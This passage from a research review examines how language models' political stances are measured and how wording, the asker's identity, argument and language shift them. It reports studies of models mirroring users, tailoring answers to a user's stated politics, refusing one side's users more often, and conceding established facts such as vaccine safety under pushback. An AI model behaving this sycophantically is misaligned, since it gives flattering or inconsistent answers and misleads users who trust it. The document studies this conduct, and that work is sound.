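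Two other language models then labelled each sentence of the replies as a report of facts or other people's views, an expression of the speaker's own stance, or filler. If their labels differed, the sentence counted as filler. The score is the share of non-filler sentences that express a stance. A reply with four reporting sentences and two stance sentences scores 2/6, or 0.33.

Every model took a stance more often when the prompt asked for its personal position than when it asked for expert opinion. The increase in the share of stances ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model from the same company. Asking for the range of opinions produced about as few stances as asking for expert opinion. Inviting the model to disagree with a confident user produced nearly as many stances as asking for its position, and in three models it produced more.

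Simply asking for the model's "take" produced stance shares of 0.27 to 0.48 in most models, yet the replies contained almost no phrases such as "I think". An audit that treats the absence of first-person wording as evidence of balance would have marked many of these replies as neutral.

Whether a model has a stable view depends more on whether it takes the same side each time than on how often it takes a side. Liu and Ren had one judge label the overall direction of each reply, then compared the labels across the three phrasings that permit a stance. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labels agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. The eight models scored between 0.22 and 0.49, so the direction was far from consistent across phrasings.

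Part of that inconsistency probably comes from the test. When the user says the answer is clear-cut, a model can "disagree" by replying that it is complicated, without changing its position on the issue. Some items, such as "The functioning of democracy in the US today", have no obvious side to support or oppose. The study also sampled each prompt only once and did not check the judges against human labels.

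The most effective phrasing has a further problem because it states that the model has its own views. This may remove a restraint on expressing views or prompt the model to play an opinionated character, and the jump in stance-taking is consistent with both explanations.

### Drawing out a position through argument

Nogueira and colleagues replaced the single question with a conversation of five exchanges. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, including abortion, a wealth tax, free will and the safety of vaccines. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who was undecided, in favour of a claim, or against it. In the direct version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed harder each time. In the indirect version, the user argued for or against the claim, or explored both sides if undecided, without ever asking for an opinion. A judge model then read the transcript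 and classified the assistant's last reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal.

If the assistant ends up on the same side with all three users, or with two of them while staying neutral or refusing to answer the third, it has taken a position that does not depend on the user. If it sides with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in another, it has mirrored them. The table gives the percentage of topics in each category for six of the assistants. The remaining topics fit neither category.

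| Assistant | Kept a position, asked directly | Kept a position, in debate | Mirrored the user, asked directly | Mirrored the user, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 55 | 24 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 61 | 32 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 21 | 55 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 11 | 21 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 3 | 34 | 95 |

Across all 13 assistants, the median rate of mirroring rose from 50% under direct questioning to 79% in debate. The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold increase, but the median rose by a factor of about 1.6. The assistants varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always ended up agreeing with a user who argued with it, while Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued against whichever side the user took.

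Assistants quickly stopped being neutral under direct questioning. The judge scored a sample of conversations turn by turn, and in 96% of those with an undecided user, the assistant had taken a side by the fourth turn. This user had given no position to copy, so persistent questioning was enough to get past the initial disclaimers. The side an assistant took could be a lean it had all along, or just the answer that ended the questioning.

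Assistants often abandoned a position they had taken with an undecided user when a new user argued the opposite. The researchers tested this on 200 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the new user, changed the assistant's verdict in 71% of them, and two weaker models each did so in about 59%. The gap was smaller when the assistant had started out neutral, with Opus changing the verdict in 84% of cases and the weaker models in 77% and 81%. Better arguments therefore seem to matter more when the assistant already holds a position, which would be odd if every stance were equally empty.

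An assistant that gives way to a user's arguments may still have a view. Arguments, unlike a user's party membership, can be good reasons to change one's mind, and an open-minded person might concede several points to each side. Some assistants also gave ground on questions that have a scientific answer. They affirmed evolution or the safety of vaccines when asked directly, but yielded to users who argued the opposite. These models can state the evidence on both subjects, so a model can concede a debate while still representing the opposite as true. An assistant that mirrors users' arguments about abortion may likewise have a view on it.

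Individual results are also noisy. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, they got the same verdict in 79%. Classifying a topic takes three verdicts, and if their errors are independent, all three will recur only about half the time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). The overall rates are much more reliable than any claim that one assistant holds a specific opinion.

### List experiments

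Survey researchers have long used list experiments to measure opinions that people prefer to hide. They split respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees several harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. The second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% agree with the sensitive one. No respondent has to reveal an answer to any single statement. The estimate is valid only if people report honest totals and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others.

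*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, and the Earth is flat). The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike and discrimination "can sometimes be justified". Each model received the basic list and each extended list 100 times, in random order, and reported only a total.

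A model that gets the facts right reports 2 for the basic list. Suppose that with the torture statement added, it reports 3 in 35 runs and 2 in the other 65. The average rises from 2 to 2.35, so the estimate is that the model endorses the statement 35% of the time.

Adding the mass surveillance statement raised the count in all three models. Adding any of the other three sensitive statements also raised it in Sonnet and Gemini, but GPT-5's count barely changed. When Chupilkin asked yes-or-no questions on the same topics, Sonnet approved of none of them, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of mass surveillance. The abstract reports "hidden approval of mass surveillance across all models", but only Sonnet's approval could be hidden, since the other two models approved openly.

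"Approval" is also too strong a word for these statements. A respondent needs to accept only one exceptional case to agree that something can sometimes be justified. A person could campaign against every existing surveillance programme and still accept that an extreme emergency might justify one. "Discrimination" is an even broader term, since it might cover a minimum age for driving.

A more basic difficulty is that the list doesn't hide the model's answer. The method protects people because nobody knows which of the harmless statements they accepted. Here the correct count for the basic list is known to be 2, so a reply of 3 reveals agreement with the fifth statement as clearly as a "yes" would. A model deliberately concealing its approval would have the same reason to conceal it in both formats. Sonnet's change of answer is easier to explain if its training in caution applies to direct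 questions about torture but carries over poorly to a counting task. That would be useful to know about the model, but it would not be evidence of a secret opinion. Chupilkin is more careful in the body of the paper, which describes "latent evaluative tendencies" and warns against treating them as true beliefs.

To check whether a longer list raises the count by itself, Chupilkin added the statement that the Sun rises in the West. The count did not change in any model, so the models do not simply report higher totals for longer lists. But this statement is so plainly false that a model can easily exclude it, so the result does not show how a model would count a statement that is debatable but harmless. A better control would be a statement of taste, such as "jazz is better than opera", on which the model declines to take sides when asked directly. If adding that statement also raised the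 count, the gap between the two formats could not be a sign of concealment, because the model would have nothing to conceal about jazz and opera.

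## Experiments that change the wording or the asker

Researchers find out what moves a model's stance by changing one feature of the prompt at a time and measuring how far the stance shifts. Working out what the stance would have been without any such influence is much harder.

### Loaded terms and slanted premises

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their swap of "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants" from a larger test called POLI-SHIFT, which compares three political signals: loaded terms, slanted premises and facts about the user. They ran the test on seven open-weight models and three closed ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The ten topics include abortion, gun control, climate policy and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and the questions concern the United States, Britain and Australia. For terms and premises, the researchers used both multiple-choice questions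 and replies of up to 50 words. Three of the seven open-weight models scored the replies. The researchers placed every stance on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores closer to the side they labelled "pro".

In one pair of prompts, one proposes British military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other proposes it to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". Swapping such terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points across all topics, all models and both formats. Every model shifted in the expected direction. The smallest shift was 0.16 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the largest was 1.55, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both in multiple choice.

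The closed models changed sides less often than the open-weight ones, in 4.2% of pairs against 16.9%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, and the other two in at most 0.9%. In written replies, the open-weight models changed sides in 9.8% of pairs by the median of the three judges, but in anywhere from 7.8% to 20.5% when a single judge scored them. Chance cannot explain most of these reversals, because random changes would go both ways, and under every judge at most 1% of pairs reversed against the direction of the wording.

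Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered a prediction that terminology would matter even when the meaning stayed the same. They later narrowed this claim because contested terms are not always exact synonyms. In the Ukraine pair, for example, "unprovoked" gives a reason to help the invaded country, while "special military operation" omits that reason. Terminology had the largest effect on Gaza (1.10 points) and the smallest on immigration (0.28), but this difference may reflect how loaded the chosen terms were rather than how firm the models' stances are.

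Slanted premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. In multiple choice, the models rated separate claims, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. A person can accept both without changing their mind about immigration policy. The open-weight models agreed on average with both sets of claims in about a fifth of topic-country combinations, which accounted for 38% of the total gap. In free text, the premise was part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A helpful reply will list mechanisms, and a judge will probably score it as opposed to immigration. These results show that models go along with a question's assumptions, but they are weak evidence that a stance on policy has changed.

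### Changing the grammar

Researchers can avoid loaded terms by changing only how a sentence is built. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) does this with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which match voters to parties. One statement is that event organisers should be able to "request" a vaccination certificate. One rewrite changes "request" to "make a request for", and others use the passive or begin with "It is the vaccination certificate that…" or "What the organizers…". The researchers also negated each statement or replaced it with its opposite, which should make a consistent model switch sides. Four small open-weight models each rated every version thirty times on a scale from 1 to 7.

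A flip meant that a model clearly took a side on both versions and the two answers conflicted. Among pairs where a model clearly took a side on both versions, 0% to 27% were flips, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. Negations and opposites caused the most flips. For example, a model might agree both that organisers should have this power and that they should not. Rewording with "make a request for" changed the answers very little.

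For the smallest Gemma model, ratings of two different policies typically differed by more than 2 points. Ratings of two versions of the same policy differed by 1.1 to 1.2 points when one version was passive or began with "It is" or "What". Repeating an identical prompt changed the rating by 0.4 points or less. Grammar therefore had about half as much influence as the policy itself, although a change in grammar gives almost no reason to change the rating. The exception is a sentence beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that…", which can suggest that organisers may request nothing else. Huang and colleagues accept that small differences in meaning may remain.

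Larger models flipped less often, but they also took a clear side less often. Because the flip rate leaves out unclear answers, some of their apparent stability could come from that exclusion.

The researchers used causal tracing, also known as activation patching, to locate these shifts inside the models. They ran the original statement and saved the model's activations at the last position in the prompt. Then they ran the rewritten statement, replaced its activations at one layer with the saved ones, and checked whether the original rating returned. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original rating best, while replacing only one component of a layer was much less effective.

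By the late layers, the activations summarise most of what the model has computed about the prompt, so copying them should copy the answer too. The result therefore doesn't mean that those layers hold the model's real view. The researchers chose the original wording as their reference point and treated it as the correct run. As they say, the method finds places where an intervention is enough to restore an answer, but not where the sensitivity to wording begins.

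### Telling the model who is asking

An asker's politics have no bearing on whether a policy is right, so changing the asker avoids the problem of hidden reasons. The third part of POLI-SHIFT put a short biography before each question, such as that of a liberal or conservative Black man in his forties with a secondary education. The biographies combined ideology, race, gender, age and education in 2,700 ways.

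Every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers toward the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Some models also refused some users more often than others. On the first attempt, Haiku refused 25.5% of prompts from conservatives and 16.2% of those from liberals, so its gap covers only the questions it answered.

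In an April 2026 test of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, Törnberg and Schimmel varied the asker's party. They collected 30,990 responses to items from the Political Compass and two sets of Pew questions. For the main comparison, they used the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, and recorded whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican voters. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Others presented the asker as a progressive Democrat or didn't describe the asker.

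When the asker was not identified, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker identified as a conservative Republican, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. It rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. It barely changed when the asker identified as a university researcher, so an introduction alone did not cause the shifts.

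Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far answers moved toward each party's typical responses. The move toward Republicans was 8.0 times as large as the move toward Democrats, but that ratio is unstable because the move toward Democrats was close to zero. When they averaged four runs, the models' mean distance from Democrats' answers was the same for a progressive asker as when no asker was named. The asymmetry is smaller in the counts of questions, which changed by 28–62 points in one direction and 10–17 in the other.

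POLI-SHIFT mostly shows the reverse. Six of eight models shifted their answers more for a liberal user than for a conservative one, measured against their answers to a user described as ideologically neutral. GPT-6 Luna, for example, moved 0.51 points for liberals and 0.17 for conservatives. The two studies used different models, questions and reference points, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But models clearly do not shift more for conservatives as a general rule. Törnberg and Schimmel chose highly partisan questions on which their models already tended to answer like Democrats, which left the models little room to move further left.

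Another explanation they propose is that models already assume a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. To test this, they asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when no asker was named, 87% when the asker was a progressive, and 19% when the asker was a conservative.

Another possible explanation for the 75% figure is that the models took the Democratic answer to be correct and assumed that people want correct answers. The models' descriptions of the unnamed asker also fit poorly with a strong assumption that the asker is left-wing. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle.

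### Two explanations for the same scores

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with a model that holds a fixed position across contexts. If a fixed position is one that always determines the model's answer, any large shift in its answers rules that out. A model could still have a stable view but adjust its answers to the asker. Some invented scores, from −2 (left) to +2 (right), illustrate why this experiment cannot reveal what that view would be.

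Suppose a model scores −1.0 by default, +0.5 for a conservative asker and −1.3 for a progressive one. Two stories fit these scores. In story A, the model's view is −1.0, it treats the unnamed asker as neutral, and it shifts by as much as 1.5 points toward a partisan asker. Its answers never go below −1.3, perhaps because it rejects the most extreme left-wing statements from any asker. In story B, the model's view is only −0.4 and it shifts by as much as 0.9 points, but it assumes the unnamed asker is two-thirds of the way to the progressive end.

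| Asker | Observed score | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | −1.0 | −1.0 + 0 = −1.0 | −0.4 − (⅔ × 0.9) = −1.0 |
| Conservative | +0.5 | −1.0 + 1.5 = +0.5 | −0.4 + 0.9 = +0.5 |
| Progressive | −1.3 | −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5, limited to −1.3 | −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3 |

Both stories fit the three scores exactly, even though the view in story A is two and a half times as far from the centre. Every view between −1.0 and −0.4 also fits if we keep the limit at −1.3 and adjust the other numbers. Even a view of exactly 0 fits if the model can move further for progressives than for conservatives. In that case, it moves 0.5 points for a conservative and 1.3 for a progressive, and responds to an unnamed asker as if they were about three-quarters of the way left. Three scores are too few to determine the model's view, how far it accommodates each side, the limit, and the politics it attributes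 to an unnamed asker.

A neutral asker would distinguish story A from story B, since the model should answer −1.0 in story A and −0.4 in story B. Törnberg and Schimmel ran a similar test on 30 questions, with an "ordinary American", a student and a retiree as the asker. The largest shift any of these askers produced was about 7% of the shift for a conservative, whereas story B predicts 40% for an asker the model considers neutral. This favours story A, but only if the models considered these askers neutral. If they imagined an ordinary American as nearly as left-wing as the default asker, story B could still be true.

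Törnberg and Schimmel also rely on a correlation across the six models. The models that leaned further left by default moved further right for a conservative asker (*r* = 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model with a firm ideology should have resisted more. However, the shift is the conservative-asker score minus the default score, so the default score is part of both quantities being correlated. If the two scores were unrelated and varied equally between models, the expected correlation would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model that starts further left also has to shift more to reach the same score. Six models give a very imprecise estimate, with a standard 95% confidence interval running from about −0.03 to 0.98.

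### The asker's identity and the asker's opinion

A user who writes "As a conservative Republican" reveals who they are but leaves the model to guess what they think about the question. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of identity and opinion separately. They asked 13 models for an opinion on short news items with evidence for both sides. One item, for example, described air-quality rules that were followed by more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for manufacturers. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups. Others included a first-person argument for one side, without saying who was making it. Three judge models scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

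For each signal, the researchers measured the gap between its rightward and leftward pull. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion. The negative gap means that it moved away from whatever the user had argued. Llama 3.3 70B had a smaller gap for identity (4.6) than for opinion (10.3). Across all 13 models, those more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. In an audit that varied only users' opinions, Kimi would have appeared resistant to sycophancy.

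The opinionated messages contained arguments based on facts in the news item, and such arguments, unlike a political label, can justify a change of answer. But the identity prompts also told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which the model could have taken as a request to tailor its answer.

In every model, when a user supplied both an identity and an opinion, the shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. When the two conflicted, the answers sometimes moved toward the user's identity instead of the stated opinion. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right for a committed conservative who had argued for the left-wing side. These figures are uncertain because the judges often disagreed about such replies and their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (*r* = 0.63).

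Fu and colleagues also gave five models a political persona of their own. The persona changed the models' starting positions but hardly affected how far a user could shift their answers. This weakens the argument that a model with a firm position would resist a conservative asker, because the persona had given these models a definite position. An assigned persona may, however, behave differently from a view that the model acquired in training.

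Some differences in how models respond to the left and the right do not look like accommodation. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 controlled debates with four open-weight models. Simulated left-wing and right-wing users sometimes defended the same position for different reasons. For example, one might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and the other because it is state overreach. Even then, the models were more receptive to the left-wing users. They were also more receptive to them when two opposing users took part in the same conversation.

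A model that simply agreed with whoever was speaking would not show this preference. The models could have a stable preference for left-wing speakers or for left-wing reasons, and a single stance score would not measure either. But when the researchers trained models further on matching sets of articles from Wikipedia or Grokipedia, they found that different political material could largely erase or reverse the preference.

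### Adding arguments to the prompt

The most direct way to test how firmly a model holds a stance is to argue against it. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 debates from Britannica's ProCon website, along with human-written arguments for each side. They asked nine models to choose between two positions, using six neutrally worded templates, and varied the arguments in the prompt. Five models answered questions on every issue, and the other four answered questions on ten issues on which those five had disagreed.

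Models often sided with the arguments in the prompt. Given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether historic statues should come down. It always favoured removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act when the prompt contained only arguments against it, but did so just 6.7% of the time when a single argument in favour was added.

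Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side on gun control in 83.3% of attempts, but it stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Balanced arguments give no overall reason to prefer either side, so the refusals were probably a response to being asked directly for an opinion.

Even the neutral templates may have affected the results. When the prompts included no arguments, average support for medical marijuana and for space colonisation was 83.3%, almost exactly five-sixths. One of the six templates could have produced the opposite answer from the other five every time, or the researchers could have scored its answers backwards.

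Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran a similar test on the 62 Political Compass propositions, using arguments written by GPT-4. Supporting and opposing arguments moved four models' answers by an average of about 0.5 to 1.4 points on a scale from −2 to +2. In one version, the model answered first, then received an argument against its answer, and still often changed sides.

### Questions on which the answer held

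None of these experiments put the same question through every kind of pressure, so none can show that a stance survives all of it. Kaur does list five propositions on which answers stayed especially rigid when arguments were added:

- "our race" has many superior qualities
- governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public
- what consenting adults do in private is no business of the state
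- no one can feel naturally homosexual
- discipline is the most important thing for children to learn

Informed people barely disagree about most of these, at least in the countries where the models' developers work. Kaur attributes some of the rigidity to safety training. Answers changed much more readily on the ordinary political questions of whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation and whether charity is better than social security.

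Triedman and Shmatikov found 21 issues on which the five fully tested models gave nearly unanimous answers before reading any arguments. For example, the models opposed book bans and agreed that golf is a sport. This initial agreement does not show that they would keep those views after reading arguments. Each model also had some issues on which one-sided arguments did not change its position.

The stance on the blockade of Qatar is a better candidate for a firm view on a contested question, because no method in Alali and colleagues' study could shift it. Asking the question as a Qatari and then as a Saudi would test whether the stance also stays the same when the asker changes.

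## The same question in different languages

Most of the experiments on how wording and the asker affect a model's answers used English. Translation changes every word of a question, and the model may also infer something about the asker from the language. If a model answers differently in Spanish, researchers first have to check whether the Spanish question means the same thing.

### When scores can be compared

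In 2001, 99% of respondents in Vietnam told the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, that they favoured military rule. A few years later only a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing in Good Authority, argues that the drop probably came from a change in the translation rather than in public opinion. The English questionnaire asked about "having the army rule", but the 2001 Vietnamese version asked about "the role of the military". It also turned a question about a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections into one about "the role of a leader", for which approval later fell from 99% to 9%.

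The Vietnamese question lacked measurement invariance, the property of working in the same way for every group that answers it. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, cites a formal definition by Meredith. Applied to languages, it requires that

*P*(answer | view, language) = *P*(answer | view)

The equation means that respondents with the same view should be equally likely to give a particular answer, whatever the language of the questionnaire. If it holds, a difference in scores between languages reflects a difference in views. Otherwise, respondents with identical views can get different scores.

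Survey researchers can use bilingual people to test whether a question works the same way in two languages. In *Language Barriers*, Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez randomly assigned 3,026 bilingual Latinos to English or Spanish questionnaires. The two groups should therefore have held the same views on average, yet some questions worked differently in the two languages. Even good translations may not remove every difference. In *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, Zavala-Rojas first established that a set of political questions measured the same thing in both of a bilingual person's languages. The attitudes people expressed in the two languages still did not match perfectly.

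Velez and colleagues could assume that their two groups held the same views. Researchers can't assume this of a multilingual model, even though the same weights produce its answers in every language, because whether its views differ by language is the point in dispute. The standard test compares groups that match on whatever the questionnaire measures. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that such matching is ill-defined for models, because language affects their overall performance. Strict invariance may also be too demanding a requirement. According to *GYROval* (2026), a well-known index of human values fails the test across countries, and its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. Researchers can still vary the translation, the wording and the questionnaire, and see which differences between languages remain.

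### Five models in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in different languages, using the official questionnaire in each. They presented every proposition in a fresh conversation and ran the whole test four times.

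All five models were on the economic left in all three languages, but their exact scores varied by language. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5 stayed between −6.3 and −6.0. Switching from English to either of the other languages also reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis.

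That count overstates how widespread the reshuffling was. On the economic axis, all four swaps between English and Spanish involved Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. The other four kept their order relative to one another. Some models also started so close together that a tiny change could reorder them. In English, the economic scores of the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another.

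To check whether the official translations were responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions of the English original. They also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows how much further right each model scored on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. Negative numbers mean it scored further left.

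| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The new translations made little difference overall. In the official versions, thirteen shifts across the two axes and three language pairs were robust, meaning they did not depend on a handful of questions. Twelve of these held up in the new translations. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had also flagged ten propositions in the official Spanish version for changes of meaning. Leaving those out did not reverse any of the robust shifts between English and Spanish.

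Rewording the questionnaire could matter at least as much as changing its language. After the rewording, GPT-3.5's move to the right disappeared, and three models that had barely moved now scored clearly further left in Spanish. Rewording the English version changed four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although the two versions ran in separate sessions. The average change between the official English and official Spanish versions was only 0.8 points.

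A second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, produced different results. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all moved left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved right. Scores differed between languages in every version of the experiment, but only Mistral Large's economic score moved in the same direction each time. A statement such as "GPT-3.5 is more right-wing in Spanish" is therefore true only for certain versions of one test.

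### Almost no differences across five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. Before comparing languages, they tested 15 models for robustness, checking for example whether an answer stayed the same when they paraphrased the statement and reversed when they negated it. Only six models passed at least half of the checks on average. In those six, the overall left-right stance did not differ significantly between English and any of the other four languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

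A model might have a separate opinion in each language, and those opinions might happen to agree. To test this, Weeber and colleagues further trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained one version of each model to prefer left-wing answers and another to prefer right-wing ones. The answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages, whereas only the English answers should have moved if the opinions were separate. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the right-wing version of Llama.

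The new lean was therefore shared between languages, but the original opinions may have been separate, because the training could have pushed all five in the same direction. Some of the comparisons also use few statements, with only 16 on migration and 19 on law and order, so a moderate gap between languages on those subjects could easily have gone undetected.

### How both results can be right

Both studies used English, Spanish and French, so the choice of languages cannot explain the disagreement. The choice of models can explain only part of it, because both studies included a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass differed by almost five points between English and French, but its answers to the voting advice statements differed significantly between languages on at most two of eight policy issues.

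The scoring probably contributed to the difference in results. Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether a model agreed or disagreed, while the Political Compass also separates strong agreement from mild agreement. A model that agrees with the same statements in both languages, but more strongly in French, will have a different compass position in each language but the same results under Weeber and colleagues' scoring.

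Averaging probably mattered too. Weeber and colleagues averaged over 72 combinations of statement wording and instructions, whereas Levy Yeyati and colleagues scored one wording at a time. If each wording pushes the score up or down by a random amount, averaging over nine independent wordings cuts the typical push to a third, and any gap between languages caused by such pushes would shrink with it. The results in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The study also used the Political Compass, but averaged over 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. Language typically moved the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, even though the 14 languages included Persian and Slovenian.

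Screening also makes language effects look smaller. If a model's answer flips when researchers reword a statement, it will probably also flip when they translate it, so the nine models that Weeber and colleagues excluded were those most likely to show language effects. Models can differ greatly in how consistent they are across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that on Swiss referendum questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 97.9% of votes and a Mistral model did so on 50.0%.

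The studies also emphasise different quantities. Weeber and colleagues mainly looked for language effects that hold across models, though they mention that some individual models had their own. In the first column of the table above, the five shifts between English and Spanish average +0.05 because those of GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large nearly cancel out, so a search for a general effect of Spanish would have found nothing there either. An auditor who wants to know about one model therefore can't rely on an average over several models or on a single version of a questionnaire.

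### Disputes between countries

In a territorial dispute, speakers of the same language may mostly take one side, whereas they disagree among themselves about issues such as taxes. Alali and colleagues chose seven issues that divide countries with different languages and asked seven models about each one in both sides' languages. The models' stances reversed between languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

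Alali and colleagues conclude that models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses, although almost two-thirds of cases did not reverse when the language changed. They suspect the training data is the cause. If Turkish texts more often defend Turkey's claims and Greek texts more often defend Greece's, a prompt in either language makes that side's arguments more likely to appear in the answer. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of a question changes how models assess the war in Ukraine, and proposes a similar explanation. It adds that information warfare may spread both sides' narratives into texts in other languages, which developers then use to train their models.

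Bad translation could also cause some of the reversals. Alali and colleagues used machine translation, and the Russian version of their question about the war in Ukraine omits the word "justified" and asks, roughly, which side "came forward" in the conflict. All seven models still sided with Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, perhaps because listing the two countries as options made the question's meaning clear enough. A choice between two sides also hides any change in assessment too small to change the answer, which may be why this result looks more stable than the one in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*.

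### Resistance that weakens outside English

A model may give similar default answers in two languages but resist pressure more in one than in the other. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as privacy or free movement, to serve another goal, such as public safety. They put the scenarios to 11 models in eight languages, and GPT-4.1 rated the written replies from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

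The researchers then added a system prompt that cast the model as "a staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. They did this in English, Romanian and Chinese. In English, the average ratings for the two personas differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings moved the least of the models, averaging only 2.4 even when it was cast as a defender of government authority. But the gap between its two personas was larger in Romanian and Chinese than in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.

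Weeber and colleagues found that training in English to change which side a model takes by default carried over almost completely to other languages. Resisting a persona is different because it means declining an instruction. A model could learn to do that mainly in English while its default stance is the same in every language, and comparing default answers across languages would not reveal this weakness. The size of the gap is uncertain because Samway and colleagues translated the replies into English before rating them. Two people who rated a sample of replies gave the same score only 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other in 95% of cases.

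### What a language effect could mean

If a difference between languages remains after new translations, rewording and averaging, one explanation is that the model has a separate view in each language. The training experiment by Weeber and colleagues counts against this, but only for five Western European languages with plenty of training text. It did not cover pairs such as Greek and Turkish, whose training texts may express opposing views.

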